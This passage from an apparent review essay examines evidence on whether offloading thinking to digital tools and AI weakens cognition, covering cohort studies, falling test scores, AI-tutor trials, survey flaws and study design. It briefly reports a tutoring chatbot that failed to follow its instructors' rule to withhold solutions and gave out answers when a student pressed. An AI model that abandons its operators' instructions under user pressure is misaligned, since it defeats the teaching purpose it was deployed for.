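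Healthier people also take up technology more readily. Someone whose memory is beginning to fail may give up online banking years before a dementia diagnosis, and would then be recorded as a non-user who became impaired. Starting with healthy people doesn't fully solve this problem, because the diseases that cause dementia often develop for a decade or more before diagnosis, and these studies lasted about six years on average. The gap between users and non-users is smaller in the studies of decline over time than in the comparison of odds, though the two measures can't be compared exactly. Slegers and colleagues' randomised trial of computer lessons found no effect either way.

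Still, it would be surprising for users to be so far ahead if decades of technology use were seriously damaging their minds. The meta-analysis is strong evidence against the large, widespread harm that the phrase "digital dementia" suggests. But it covers people who went to school and learnt their jobs before they had these tools, so its findings may not apply to a child who starts using an AI assistant at seven. Margondai and colleagues also hypothesise that generative AI might do more harm than older tools because it can take over reasoning too.

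### Hours and access are not delegation

A claim about delegation needs a record of what people delegated. The table sets out what each study recorded.

| Study | Digital use or practice recorded | What people were tested on |
|---|---|---|
| Madigan and colleagues | Weekly screen hours | Development |
| Yamamoto and colleagues | Television and DVD hours | Development |
| Yang and colleagues (France) | Screen hours, television at meals | Language, reasoning, development |
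| Yang and colleagues (Norway) | Screen hours, own device, parents' phone and social media use | Vocabulary, grammar |
| Sauce and colleagues | Hours of watching, socialising, gaming | Intelligence |
| Nagata and colleagues | Hours of social media | Memory, mental rotation |
| Hernæs and colleagues | Access to cable television | Cognitive ability |
| Malamud and Pop-Eleches | A voucher for a home computer | School marks, Raven's Matrices |
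| Benge and Scullin | General technology use | Cognitive impairment or decline |
| Hanushek and colleagues | How often people read and calculate | Literacy, numeracy |

None of these studies measured delegation. Hanushek and colleagues came closest, because they recorded whether people practised a skill, but they did not record whether a tool did part of the work. Beaudoin, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Systematic research is needed on the potential effects of lifelong technology experience*, reviewed research on creativity, adaptability and decision-making. They found that researchers have studied how particular products affect simpler abilities, such as how search engines affect memory, but have rarely asked how a lifetime of using technology affects complex thinking.

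The study that retested 13 drivers and the Chinese school records do cover reliance on a particular tool over years, which is close to delegation. The drivers were tested on way-finding and the students on school subjects, but neither group took a separate test of general capacity. Another group of long-term studies measures general abilities but not delegation.

The cohort studies are less relevant to offloading than to overload and displacement, in which screen time replaces talk, play or sleep. But hours of viewing are a rough measure of overload, because a quiet film doesn't interrupt anyone. Dutch surveys that tracked media multitasking among adolescents came closer to measuring it, and found signs of a lasting effect only among the younger pupils.

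### Falling scores in whole populations

Intelligence scores rose in many countries for most of the twentieth century, a trend known as the Flynn effect. They have since begun to fall in some rich countries, including Norway, and people who worry about digital tools often cite this as evidence of harm. Sauce and colleagues point out that researchers have also proposed older mothers, immigration, economic decline, and larger families among less intelligent parents as possible causes.

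Bratsberg and Rogeberg (2018) tested several of these explanations at once. They linked Norway's military intelligence tests to family records for men born between 1962 and 1991. Scores rose for men born up to the mid-1970s and then fell, and the same rise and fall appeared between brothers. During the decline, younger brothers scored lower than older ones by about as much as the population trend would predict. Immigration and differences in family size would not produce this gap, because brothers have the same parents. So the cause of the decline is something that changed in the surroundings of children in the same family.

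Satellite navigation, smartphones and AI assistants came too late to start this decline, and smartphones came too late to explain most of it. A man born in 1976 turned 18 in 1994, when hardly any Norwegian homes had internet access. The youngest men in the study turned 18 in 2009, two years after the first iPhone went on sale. Commercial television fits the dates better, and the cable study found that it lowered boys' scores. Television could therefore be one of several causes, though it would have acted by taking up boys' time, not by doing their thinking for them.

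School results fit smartphones as a cause somewhat better. On PISA, the OECD's test of 15-year-olds in reading, mathematics and science, average reading scores in rich countries have fallen since about 2012, as smartphones became common. Mathematics scores held steady until 2018, then dropped by about 15 points by 2022, on a scale where 100 points was originally one standard deviation. The pandemic closed schools between those two tests. The 2022 tests took place before ChatGPT came out, so AI assistants like it can't have caused the fall.

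The pattern fits individual countries less well. Finland's average mathematics score fell from 548 in 2006 to 519 in 2012, and the decline had begun by 2009, when few 15-year-olds had a smartphone. PISA also moved from paper to computers in most countries in 2015, which makes comparisons between earlier and later scores less certain.

The OECD's survey of adult skills tested people aged 16 to 65 in about 2012 and again in 2022 and 2023. Literacy improved significantly only in Finland and Denmark, and it stagnated or fell in the other countries that took part both times. Numeracy improved in eight countries. If delegating mental work to tools were driving the decline, numeracy should have fallen first, because people have used calculators and spreadsheets for arithmetic for far longer than they have used tools to read for them. Finland and Denmark are also among the most digitally connected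 countries in Europe, so internet access alone can't explain which countries declined.

Reading may have suffered because people now spend less time on long texts and so get less practice, which can happen without any cognitive offloading. These surveys can't show whether any individual read less and then got worse at reading, because they test different people each time.

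## When does delegating mental work help rather than harm?

In some trials, students learned less with AI help, and in others they learned more. The difference may depend on which part of a task people hand over, whether the tool gives answers or hints, whether they already have the skill, whether they check the output, and how old they are. Researchers have assigned some of these conditions at random, but in studies where people choose how to use a tool, careful users may do better only because careful people do better anyway.

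### AI aids that teachers design

Li, Bray and colleagues (2026), in *Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities*, studied 7,200 students in 55 classes over three semesters. Most of the courses were in statistics, data analysis or related subjects. Each instructor designed an AI aid for their own course, and the researchers randomly chose which classes got theirs that term and which had to wait. In 19 classes, the AI coached students with questions without giving them the solution. Other classes got practice-exam generators or simulated clients who challenged students' decisions.

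The exams were supervised, so students could not use AI in them. Li and colleagues compared each class's scores with those of the same instructor's students in earlier terms, then compared the changes in classes with and without AI aids. Individual students' scores rose by 0.32 SD more in the classes with AI aids. The gain based on class averages was 0.26 SD, which is the safer figure because the individual records leave out students in AI classes who didn't agree to share their data. With that gain, the average student would outscore about 60 per cent of similar students without the aid. The plausible range is 0.02 to 0.51 SD, so the true gain could be very small.

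Students in the other classes could still use ordinary chatbots. The trial therefore suggests that an aid built for the course is better than leaving students to find their own, but it can't show whether students would learn more with no AI. Some of the gain may also come from the instructors, who had volunteered and knew which group they were in. University instructors usually set their own exams, and students liked getting practice questions close to those they expected on the exam. Such practice may raise marks more than understanding. The trial was also too small to show which kinds of aid worked.

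### A proof course where only homework improved

Chen, Judicke and colleagues (2026), in *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?*, found no such gain in a Carnegie Mellon University course on mathematical proof. They randomly assigned 153 students to get AI support after either the first or the second midterm exam. The support was a chatbot instructed to give hints but not full solutions, and a feedback tool that commented on proofs only after students submitted them.

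While only the early group had access to AI, it scored 2.56 points higher on homework than the other group. On the second midterm, taken without AI, it scored 2.47 points lower after adjustment for first-midterm scores. That deficit could be due to chance, since the plausible range runs from a loss of 5.60 points to a gain of 0.66, but any benefit is probably small. If scores were spread about as widely as on the first midterm, where the standard deviation was roughly 12 points, a gain of 0.26 SD would be about 3 points, which is above that range.

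After both groups had access, students who sent the chatbot more messages did worse on the third midterm, by about 3 points per 100 messages, while those who used the feedback tool more did not. Chen and colleagues recommend against using open-ended chatbots as tutors. Their evidence for preferring the feedback tool is weak because students chose which tool to use and how much. A student who is confused by the material will probably ask more questions and also score lower, even if the chatbot does no harm. The randomised comparison can't separate the tools' effects because students got both at once.

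The proof students had AI support for only two homework assignments before the exam, whereas the aids in the 19-university trial ran for a whole term. The chatbot also did not reliably follow its instructions to withhold solutions. One student answered its guiding questions with "I don't know, tell me", then asked for the answer outright, and got more of the solution each time.

### A tutor for a new topic

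The physicists Gregory Kestin and Kelly Miller tested a more tightly controlled AI tutor at Harvard, in a trial published in a journal in 2025. Harvard Gazette's *Professor tailored AI tutor to physics course. Engagement doubled* (2024) reports the preliminary results. Each of 194 students learned one topic from the tutor at home and another in class, where students solve problems together and an instructor gives feedback. The order was random. On a test after each lesson, students averaged 4.4 for the tutor and 3.6 for the class. They gained about twice as much from the tutor, which implies that they started at around 2.8.

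According to KQED's *An AI Tutor Helped Harvard Students Learn More Physics in Less Time*, the tutor gave one step at a time and encouraged students to try before it revealed an answer. The researchers supplied it with correct solutions so it would make fewer mistakes. They supervised the home sessions by video, so the trial can't show whether students would use the tutor as well on their own.

Kestin and Miller compared the tutor with a good class, not with unaided study. Their result shows that AI can introduce a new topic well, but they tested students immediately, so it is unclear how long the advantage lasted. In the article carried by KQED, Kestin told Jill Barshay of The Hechinger Report that early signs were promising for homework on basic problems but not on advanced ones.

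### Hints and first attempts

In the Turkish trial, a tutor that gave hints prevented the loss that an ordinary chatbot caused. Liu and colleagues also found better results among people who asked for hints than among those who took answers, but participants chose how to use the assistant rather than being randomly assigned. Hints did not improve learning in a randomized programming experiment described by Contractor and Reyes, which compared a hint-giving tutor, ChatGPT and no AI. Both AI groups did better on the exercise, but neither scored higher than the control group on a supervised test without AI (−0.07 SD for the tutor and −0.01 SD for ChatGPT).

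The order of work may also matter. In *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (2026), people who had AI from the start did better on a critical-thinking task when time was short and worse when they had enough time. Working alone first had the opposite effect. Trying a task alone first seems worthwhile when there is time, although this result is about performance on the task, not what people could do later.

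### What the user already knows

Beginners often gain most from AI while they are using it. *Verified, not generated* (2026) cites a study in which an assistant trained on successful customer-support agents' conversations raised novices' productivity most. It argues that weaker users benefit when the tool's output is reliable, and that harm comes when users must judge the output themselves. It also describes an experiment in which consultants who used AI on a task beyond the AI's abilities were less likely to reach the right answer than those who worked without it.

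People who already know more may learn more when they work with AI. *Learning behavior accounts for background-related advantage in AI-assisted education* (2026) reports a randomised experiment with 318 university students. Those with more prior knowledge were more likely to try a problem first, check the AI's replies and correct its mistakes, and they tended to benefit more. The link between prior knowledge and exam scores weakened substantially once the researchers accounted for this behaviour. But they didn't assign it, so checking may partly be a sign of ability. If AI did cause the fall in Polish doctors' unaided detection of adenomas, experience doesn't always protect people from losing skills.

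An exchange from the proof course shows why checking takes knowledge. A student was counting the five-card hands with exactly two jacks. He or she chose two jacks, then three different ranks for the other cards and a suit for each:

student's count: 6 × 220 × 64 = 84,480

correct count: 6 × 17,296 = 103,776

The student's method misses hands in which the other cards share a rank, such as two queens and a five. The chatbot wrongly replied that the method counted some hands more than once. A student would already have to understand the problem to notice the chatbot's mistake.

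### Dependent and autonomous offloading

In *Not all cognitive offloading is equal*, Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026) distinguish two ways of using AI. In dependent offloading, people let it do the core thinking and accept the result with little evaluation. In autonomous offloading, they use its suggestions as a starting point and compare them with their own reasoning. The researchers surveyed 589 students and young workers three times, two weeks apart. The table shows the correlations between each habit in the first survey and people's later ratings of themselves.

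| Self-rating | Dependent offloading | Autonomous offloading |
|---|---|---|
| AI saves me time and effort | 0.22 | 0.22 |
| I can do similar tasks without AI | −0.23 | 0.20 |
| I have new ideas | −0.13 | 0.21 |
| I think deeply about information | −0.16 | 0.28 |
| I can reach my own conclusions | −0.30 | 0.14 |

Both habits felt equally useful at the time, so people may not notice when they are delegating too much. The two were almost uncorrelated (0.08), so the same person can do both. The rest of the table is weak evidence about ability, because nobody took a test and people who see themselves as independent thinkers will probably say so in most of their answers. The surveys also measured each outcome only once, so they can't show that anyone's thinking changed.

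### Training people to judge when they need a reminder

People may delegate too much because they misjudge their own memory. Ngai and Gilbert (2026), in *Metacognitive training facilitates optimal cognitive offloading*, tested a remedy in two randomised experiments. They used a version of the circle-dragging task in which people can remember an item for 10 points or use a reminder for fewer. The value at which the two options are equally good is:

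break-even value = 10 × accuracy from memory ÷ accuracy with reminders

In the first experiment, with 164 people, the untrained group got 65 per cent right from memory and 97 per cent with reminders, so they should have switched to reminders at about 6.7 points. They switched at about 5.1, a bias of 1.6 points. The trained group, who had done five practice rounds in which they predicted their score and then learned the real one, had a bias of 0.8 points.

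The second experiment, with 416 people, did not repeat this result. Trained people leaned towards reminders slightly more than untrained people, but their choices were closer to the best one when both too many and too few reminders counted as errors. The average error fell from 2.42 to 1.99 points, a modest gain of 0.26 SD on a measure the researchers had not registered in advance. Making predictions without feedback did not reliably improve choices. An earlier study with similar training improved people's self-estimates but not their use of reminders, perhaps because participants received no bonus for choosing well. Ngai and Gilbert tested people in the same session and on the same task as the training, so it is unclear whether the training would change how anyone uses a phone calendar.

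### Children who had to offload everything

Armitage, Jones and Redshaw (2025), in *Children Show More Selective Cognitive Offloading After First Being Compelled to Offload*, gave 128 Australian children aged six to nine some sheets of stick figures, placed upside down on a turntable. Sometimes the children counted blue faces, which is just as easy upside down, and sometimes they counted raised arms, which is easier with the sheet upright. The researchers assigned children to two groups at random, balanced for age and sex. In the first half, one group had to turn every sheet and the other could not turn any. In the second half, all the children could choose whether to turn the sheets.

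Eight- and nine-year-olds who had been forced to turn every sheet now turned the arm-counting sheets more often than those in the other group, but not the face-counting ones. The experience seems to have taught them where turning helped. It made no difference to six- and seven-year-olds. Adults were less selective in an experiment that Armitage and colleagues cite, where people who had to use Google for hard trivia questions went on to use it more for easy ones. But Google can still help somewhat with an easy question, while turning a sheet doesn't help anyone count blue faces.

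When the children could choose, turning the sheets made them neither more accurate nor faster overall. Armitage and colleagues suggest that the children may have wanted to think less rather than do better, as expected value of control theory would predict. The experiment covered 16 trials, so it can't show the effects of making such choices for years.

### Reminders for older people and people with memory problems

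Older adults do worse than younger ones in laboratory tests of remembering to do things, but Gilbert found little evidence in the literature of an equivalent deficit in daily life. One proposed reason is that older adults use reminders more often or more effectively. They may also be less confident in their memory, and Gilbert and colleagues point out that this should lead them to set more reminders.

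For people with impaired memory, the gain in daily functioning can matter more than the lost practice. In a laboratory pilot, ten people with mild cognitive impairment or mild dementia completed more everyday tasks with phone prompts (Hackett, Lehman and colleagues, 2020, *SmartPrompt Reminder Application Improves Everyday Task Completion and Reduces Inefficient Behaviors*). *Metamemory* describes a four-week randomised trial in which 52 people with memory problems forgot less when they used a reminder app or a voice recorder. Everyone had one of the two aids, so the trial can't show how they would have done without either.

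*Effects of the Digital App “Support, Monitoring and Reminder Technology”* (Ghani, Thant and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger trial, with 1,078 people with mild cognitive impairment in Spain and Sweden. In addition to their usual care, half got a tablet app with memory games and reminders for medicines and appointments. After 18 months, their quality of life was 0.75 points higher than the control group's on a scale from 13 to 52. They did not take their medicines significantly more reliably. Their scores on a short test of general cognitive function did not differ significantly from the control group's, so there was no sign that the app had sped up their decline. But the test is coarse, about 40 per cent of participants dropped out, and the control group could use other reminders.

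### Where the freed effort goes

A tool can also help by leaving people more effort for the harder parts of a task, as some randomised experiments show. Students who saved one word list learned more of the next, and undergraduates with AI in Contractor and Reyes's trial spent a larger share of their 35 minutes reading and searching. But in both cases, the researchers decided how long people worked or what they did next. In the Chinese county, where pupils decided for themselves, most AI users finished their homework early, though those who worked as long as non-users did about as well in exams.

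Reducing mental effort does not always save time. In *The efficiency-gain illusion* (2026), AI reduced mental effort on 17 of 24 tasks but slowed people down on five, including naming the colour made by mixing white and black.

*Generative AI and the Reallocation of Time* (2026) surveyed workers about what they do with the time they save. Some of it can go to leisure during working hours and some to other tasks. The share of working time spent on fulfilling tasks rose in some occupations and fell in others. But fulfilling work isn't necessarily demanding, so these answers don't show whether people used the time for harder thinking. A better test would assign the tool at random, let people use the saved time as they liked, record what they did with it, and then test them without the tool.

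## How far does the evidence rest on short-term, single-task or self-reported studies?

Reviews that warn of lasting harm mostly draw on studies that measured each person only once. Žnidarič and colleagues collected 937 papers on the negative effects of digital technology on thinking. Of these, 584 report data and the rest are theory or reviews. Only 21 of the 584 concern AI. Most often, the researchers measured about 100 people once. The AI papers rely overwhelmingly on self-reports.

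A sample of 100 is small for this subject. With that many people, a correlation has to reach about 0.20 to be statistically significant. In the larger studies of media multitasking, the correlation with working memory averaged about 0.10. A study would need about 780 people to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a link that weak. A study of 100 will usually miss it, and any significant link it does find will appear at least twice as strong as it really is.

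### A collection of harms

Žnidarič and colleagues included only papers that document harm or theorise about it, which they say rules out any conclusion about the net effect of technology. They did not judge the quality of the papers or record the size of the effects. Like doctors' reports of a new drug's side effects, their review shows which harms to look for. It can't show how common those harms are, because they didn't search for studies that found a benefit. Their search also ended in August 2025, before the Chinese school records and most of the better AI trials came out.

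They write that "reviews" link sustained offloading and overload to a longer-term weakening of executive control and reasoning, but the only review they cite for this is by Ali and colleagues. They cite it in at least eight other places, on subjects as different as creativity, social isolation and dopamine, so a reader could easily mistake one narrative review for a body of evidence.

Their wording also gets stronger as the paper goes on, though their evidence supports only the cautious version. In the abstract, the erosion of thinking by AI is "hypothesized". They later acknowledge that direct evidence of progressive brain change within individuals remains limited. Yet in the discussion, they write that the brain networks needed for unaided thinking "suffer from disuse atrophy" once offloading becomes a habit.

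### A survey of 666 people

In *AI Tools in Society*, one of the best-known surveys on AI and critical thinking, Gerlich (2025) concludes that people who use AI more think less critically, partly because they offload more. He recruited 666 people in the United Kingdom through social media and gave them 23 questions, five of them about background. The table shows what the other 18 covered.

| Measure | Questions | Examples |
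|---|---|---|
| AI use | 5 | How often people use AI tools, such as virtual assistants and recommendation algorithms, and how far they rely on them for decisions |
| Cognitive offloading | 5 | How often people use search engines, and whether they use a phone to remember things |
| Critical thinking | 8 | How often people evaluate sources, and how confident they are that they can spot fake news |

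All eight critical-thinking questions in Gerlich's survey ask people to rate themselves. Gerlich writes that he drew on the Halpern Critical Thinking Assessment, an established test with 25 multiple-choice questions and 25 that require written answers, but his published questionnaire contains no problems to solve. The survey therefore measured how carefully people believe they judge information. Someone who has never noticed being misled might rate herself higher than someone who has learnt how easily people are misled.

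The questions also don't match the conclusion well. None of the offloading questions mentions AI. One asks whether technology has made finding information faster, and nearly everyone would agree that it has. Half of the critical-thinking questions are about information from AI tools, so it is unclear how someone who doesn't use those tools should answer.

Gerlich gives the main correlations twice, with different values.

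| Correlation between | First table | Second table |
|---|---|---|
| AI use and offloading | 0.89 | 0.72 |
| AI use and critical thinking | −0.49 | −0.68 |
| Offloading and critical thinking | −0.48 | −0.75 |

Squaring a correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that goes with the other, so AI use would account for 24 per cent of the variation in critical thinking by the first table and 46 per cent by the second. Gerlich does not explain the discrepancy. In his text, −0.494 is the correlation between AI use and a single question about evaluating sources, so the first table may refer to that question alone.

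He also used a more flexible statistical model, which accounted for 37 per cent of the differences in critical thinking. Such models can fit chance patterns in the data, so researchers test them on people whose answers weren't used to fit the model. In that test, the figure fell to about 12 per cent.

In September 2025 the journal published a *Correction* (2025) because the original paper had printed one table twice. The replacement table covers a different outcome, measured by a single question on how often people do things that require deep concentration, such as reading books or solving puzzles. But its figures for the effect of education are identical to those for critical thinking. This would almost never happen with two different outcomes, so at least one of the tables is probably still wrong. If the figures belong to critical thinking, education accounts for more than three quarters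 of the differences between people's scores, whereas the correlation of 0.34 that Gerlich reports between education and critical thinking implies about 12 per cent. The correction states that the conclusions are unaffected.

### Why the survey can't show direction

Even if its figures were accurate, the survey couldn't show whether AI use weakens critical thinking, because people who dislike checking sources may use AI more. Age and education could also explain part of the link, since the youngest group used AI most and rated their critical thinking lowest. Nearly half of the sample had doctorates, so the results may not apply to the general public.

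Gerlich tries to get closer to a cause with a mediation analysis, which splits the link between two things into a part that runs through a third and a part that doesn't:

total link = link through offloading + remaining link

−0.42 = −0.25 + −0.17

By this calculation, offloading accounts for 60 per cent of the link between AI use and weaker critical thinking. But the calculation assumes the direction of cause and can't test it. We can use the correlations in the second table to run it in both directions. If AI use leads to offloading and offloading to weaker critical thinking, offloading accounts for 57 per cent of the link. If weaker critical thinking leads to offloading and offloading to more AI use, it accounts for 53 per cent. The data fit both explanations about equally well.

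Gerlich names self-reports and possible sample bias as limitations, and he calls for experiments and for studies that follow people over several years.

Testing people's reasoning directly solves only one of these problems. In *Critical Thinking in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, Bari, Islam and colleagues (2026) gave 22 people seven puzzles, including the well-known one in which a bat and a ball together cost $1.10. People who agreed more strongly that AI had reduced their patience with problems tended to score lower, with a correlation of −0.36. With so few people, the plausible range for the correlation is about −0.68 to 0.07, so there may be no link. The researchers call their findings exploratory.

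### Reported effort at work

In *The Impact of Generative AI on Critical Thinking*, Lee, Sarkar and colleagues (2025) surveyed 319 people who use generative AI in knowledge work. They described 936 tasks they had done with AI and reported whether they had thought critically about each one and how much effort it took compared with doing it without AI. People with more confidence in the AI reported less critical thinking, while those with more confidence in themselves reported more.

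Lee and colleagues surveyed office workers about how hard they felt they had worked while using AI, but did not test them without it. The survey therefore does not show that AI made them worse at thinking. Lower effort is only the first step from delegation to weaker reasoning. Lee and colleagues present the loss of independent problem-solving skill only as a possibility.

Lower effort can also be sensible. A manager who skims an AI draft of a routine meeting invitation is probably right not to spend ten minutes on it. Skimming a contract would be a problem, but an average over many kinds of task can't separate the two cases. Participants also had to compare their effort with how hard the task would have been without AI, which they could only imagine.

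### Tests that work for groups but not for individuals

Replacing questionnaires with laboratory tests brings other difficulties. A single test is a poor gauge of executive control because it also measures other things. A person's Stroop score, for example, depends on reading speed as well as inhibition. Suppose that different tests of inhibition correlate with one another at only 0.2. If what they share is inhibition, one test alone reflects mostly something else:

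share due to the common ability = (number of tests × 0.2) ÷ (1 + (number of tests − 1) × 0.2)

The share is 20 per cent for one test and 50 per cent (0.8 ÷ 1.6) for the average of four tests. A difference on one Stroop test therefore shows little about inhibition in general, and finding no difference on that test does not rule out a difference in inhibition.

Hedge, Powell and Sumner (2018), in *The reliability paradox*, gave people seven classic tests of attention and control, including the Stroop task, and repeated them later. If a test measures a stable ability, people who score high the first time should score high again. The agreement between the two sets of scores, called reliability, ranged from 0 to 0.82, where 1 would be perfect, and was low for most of the tests.

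These tests are popular because they produce the same effect in almost everyone, and that is also what makes them bad at ranking people. Suppose nearly everybody is about 100 milliseconds slower on the mismatched words of the Stroop task. True slowdowns vary from person to person with a standard deviation of 20 milliseconds, and chance adds an error of the same size to each score:

reliability = 20² ÷ (20² + 20²) = 0.5

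The average slowdown of 100 milliseconds is unmistakable, but half of the variation between people's scores is noise. Noise of this kind hides real links. If heavy multitasking and inhibition truly correlate at −0.30, and the reliability is 0.5 for the test and 0.7 for the questionnaire on multitasking, researchers will on average observe:

−0.30 × √(0.5 × 0.7) ≈ −0.18

The weak results from laboratory tests of multitaskers limit how strong the link between multitasking and control of attention can be, but they don't prove that there is no link. Under the same assumptions, an observed correlation of 0.05 would correspond to a true one of about 0.08, which is still very weak.

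Ratings and tests of executive control also agree poorly with each other. Toplak, West and Stanovich (2013) reviewed studies that had used both and found a median correlation of 0.19. Both can matter, because a student who scores well on inhibition tests but never finishes an essay has a real problem, even though the underlying ability may not have weakened.

A survey that measures both the habit and the outcome with the same questionnaire has an additional weakness, because a low mood can affect both answers. People also misremember how much they use their devices. Parry, Davidson and colleagues (2021) combined studies comparing people's estimates with device records and found a correlation of only 0.38.

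### A retracted meta-analysis

Evidence that AI helps learning has similar weaknesses. Wang and Fan's meta-analysis, published in May 2025, combined 51 studies, but its estimate of 0.87 SD is no longer usable because the paper was retracted. People had opened the paper 492,000 times, according to Government Technology's *Science Journal Retracts Oft-Cited Paper on Positive Impact of ChatGPT* (2026). Wang and Fan had recommended that governments promote ChatGPT in schools and universities.

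Within weeks of publication, the Finnish researcher Ilkka Tuomi pointed out that Wang and Fan had not assessed the quality of the 51 studies, and that 33 of them had fewer than 35 students in the ChatGPT group. *Substantial Errors Invalidate the Conclusion from Wang and Fan (2025)* lists errors in copying data from the original studies, inconsistent reporting and problems in the analysis, and includes a request that the editors consider retraction. The journal, *Humanities & Social Sciences Communications*, retracted Wang and Fan's paper on 22 April 2026, but its notice did not specify the discrepancies.

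The retraction removes one estimate of ChatGPT's benefit to learning, but it doesn't show that ChatGPT harms learning. It also weakens one argument for harm. Žnidarič and colleagues cite Wang and Fan for the claim that ChatGPT's benefits shrink with long-term use, which they take as a sign of over-reliance. That claim now needs another source.

Barshay (2026), in *39 meta-analyses, 39 positive findings*, reports that all 39 meta-analyses of AI in education found substantial benefits. Patrick O'Neill, a professor at an Indiana community college, audited 14 of them and found serious flaws, including impossible statistics and references to works that don't exist. Some of the underlying studies did not use comparable groups. In one, nursing students who studied for three hours a week with an instructor using AI did better than students who had no study sessions. Another study measured whether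 chatting with a bot made students less anxious, not whether they learned.

O'Neill also found that two thirds of journals' calls for papers on AI in education specifically invited research on its benefits. A meta-analysis of papers selected this way will tend to find benefits. According to the National Education Policy Center, Lawson and colleagues separately checked the studies behind two ChatGPT meta-analyses, including Wang and Fan's, and found that most of the studies did not give the comparison group equivalent teaching.

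### What the stronger studies lack

The better studies of tools and thinking each lack something that the long-term claim requires. The table compares some of them.

| Study | Random assignment | Time covered | What people did without the tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liu and colleagues, fractions and reading | Yes | About 15 minutes | Three problems |
| Barcaui, ChatGPT for study | Yes | 45 days | A test on the course topic |
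| Strömberg and colleagues, Chinese pupils | No | Up to 30 months | School exams |
| Budzyń and colleagues, Polish doctors | No | Six months | Colonoscopies |
| Dahmani and Bohbot, satellite navigation | No | Three years | Finding their way |
| Sauce and colleagues, children's screen use | No | Two years | Intelligence tests |

Only Sauce and colleagues tested a general capacity, and they did not record delegation.

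### What a decisive study would need

A decisive study would need to assign delegation at random and continue for at least a year. Researchers can't forbid half a population to use AI, and it would be unethical to make pupils use a tool that might harm them. They could instead give one group an assistant that provides full answers and the other an assistant that requires an attempt first. This would test delegation itself, since both groups would have AI. Device records would show how much each person delegated, so the study wouldn't have to rely on self-reports.

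A sound natural experiment could serve instead. Žnidarič and colleagues mention research by Ackermann and colleagues (2023) in which the expansion of fast internet lowered young adults' scores for both reasoning and acquired knowledge. Those outcomes are close to what the long-term claim is about, but fast internet brings films and games as well as tools that do people's thinking, so the research can't isolate the effect of delegating thinking. Chatbots are harder to study this way because they became available in most places at almost the same time.

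Participants would take several tests each of working memory, inhibition and switching before the study, along with Raven's Matrices and a test of judging arguments. They would repeat these tests without the tool during the study and at the end. They would also be tested on the skill they had been delegating, such as algebra, to show whether any loss had spread beyond that skill. Paying some participants for right answers would help distinguish low effort from low ability. The researchers would also have to name their main outcome in advance, because with 12 independent tests at the 5 per cent significance level and no real effect, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95¹², or about 46 per cent.

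In the last part, the researchers withdraw the tool and follow both groups as they work unaided for about three months, to see whether any gap closes. This would be the hardest part to enforce. Many participants in Castelo and colleagues' trial did not keep mobile internet blocked for even two weeks.

The number of people depends on the smallest effect worth detecting:

people per group = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² ÷ (effect in SD)²

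In the formula, 1.96 sets the risk of a false alarm at 5 per cent, and 0.84 sets the chance of detecting a real effect at 80 per cent. Detecting an effect of 0.2 SD takes 15.68 ÷ 0.04, or about 390 people per group. Detecting 0.1 SD takes about 1,570, because halving the effect quadruples the number needed. Effects that small are worth looking for, since an extra year of compulsory schooling appears to raise intelligence scores by only about 0.14 SD.

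Practical complications change these numbers a good deal, as the table shows.

| Situation | People per group for 0.2 SD | People per group for 0.1 SD |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal conditions | 390 | 1,570 |
| One person in five drops out | 490 | 1,960 |
| The groups' delegation differs by only half as much as planned | 1,570 | 6,270 |
| Researchers assign whole classes of 25 | 1,330 | 5,330 |
| Researchers adjust for scores on the same tests at the start | 200 | 800 |

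The third row allows for a likely problem, which is that some people won't follow their group's instructions. If 80 per cent of one group delegates heavily and 30 per cent of the other does so anyway, the difference in delegation is only 50 percentage points, and an effect of 0.2 SD shrinks to 0.1. Lapses of this kind occurred in Shen and Tamkin's pilot studies. The fourth row assumes that a tenth of the variation in scores lies between classes, since pupils with the same teacher tend to do similarly well. The last row assumes that scores at the start and end correlate at 0.7, so adjusting for starting scores removes about half of the variation between people.

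A study also has to be large enough for a finding of no effect to be convincing. If a study with 390 people per group found no difference at all, a loss of up to 0.14 SD would still be plausible. With 1,570 per group, that limit would fall to about 0.07 SD.

The randomised trials that follow AI users over time last much less than a year and mostly measure outcomes other than reasoning or executive control. Mitchell, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Long-term Measurements*, call for more research on the lasting effects of chatbots and describe five controlled studies as examples. The longest ran for 12 weeks and the others for three or four. They measured outcomes such as loneliness, intimacy and emotional dependence, and none measured reasoning or executive control. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that people drop out of long trials, that volunteers differ from other users, and that people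 may use a chatbot differently when they know researchers are recording them.

Researchers could look for a general loss or gain at little extra cost by adding tests to a trial that is already planned. In another trial like the one of instructor-designed AI aids at 19 universities, they could give students Raven's Matrices and several tests of executive control at the start and again a year after the course.
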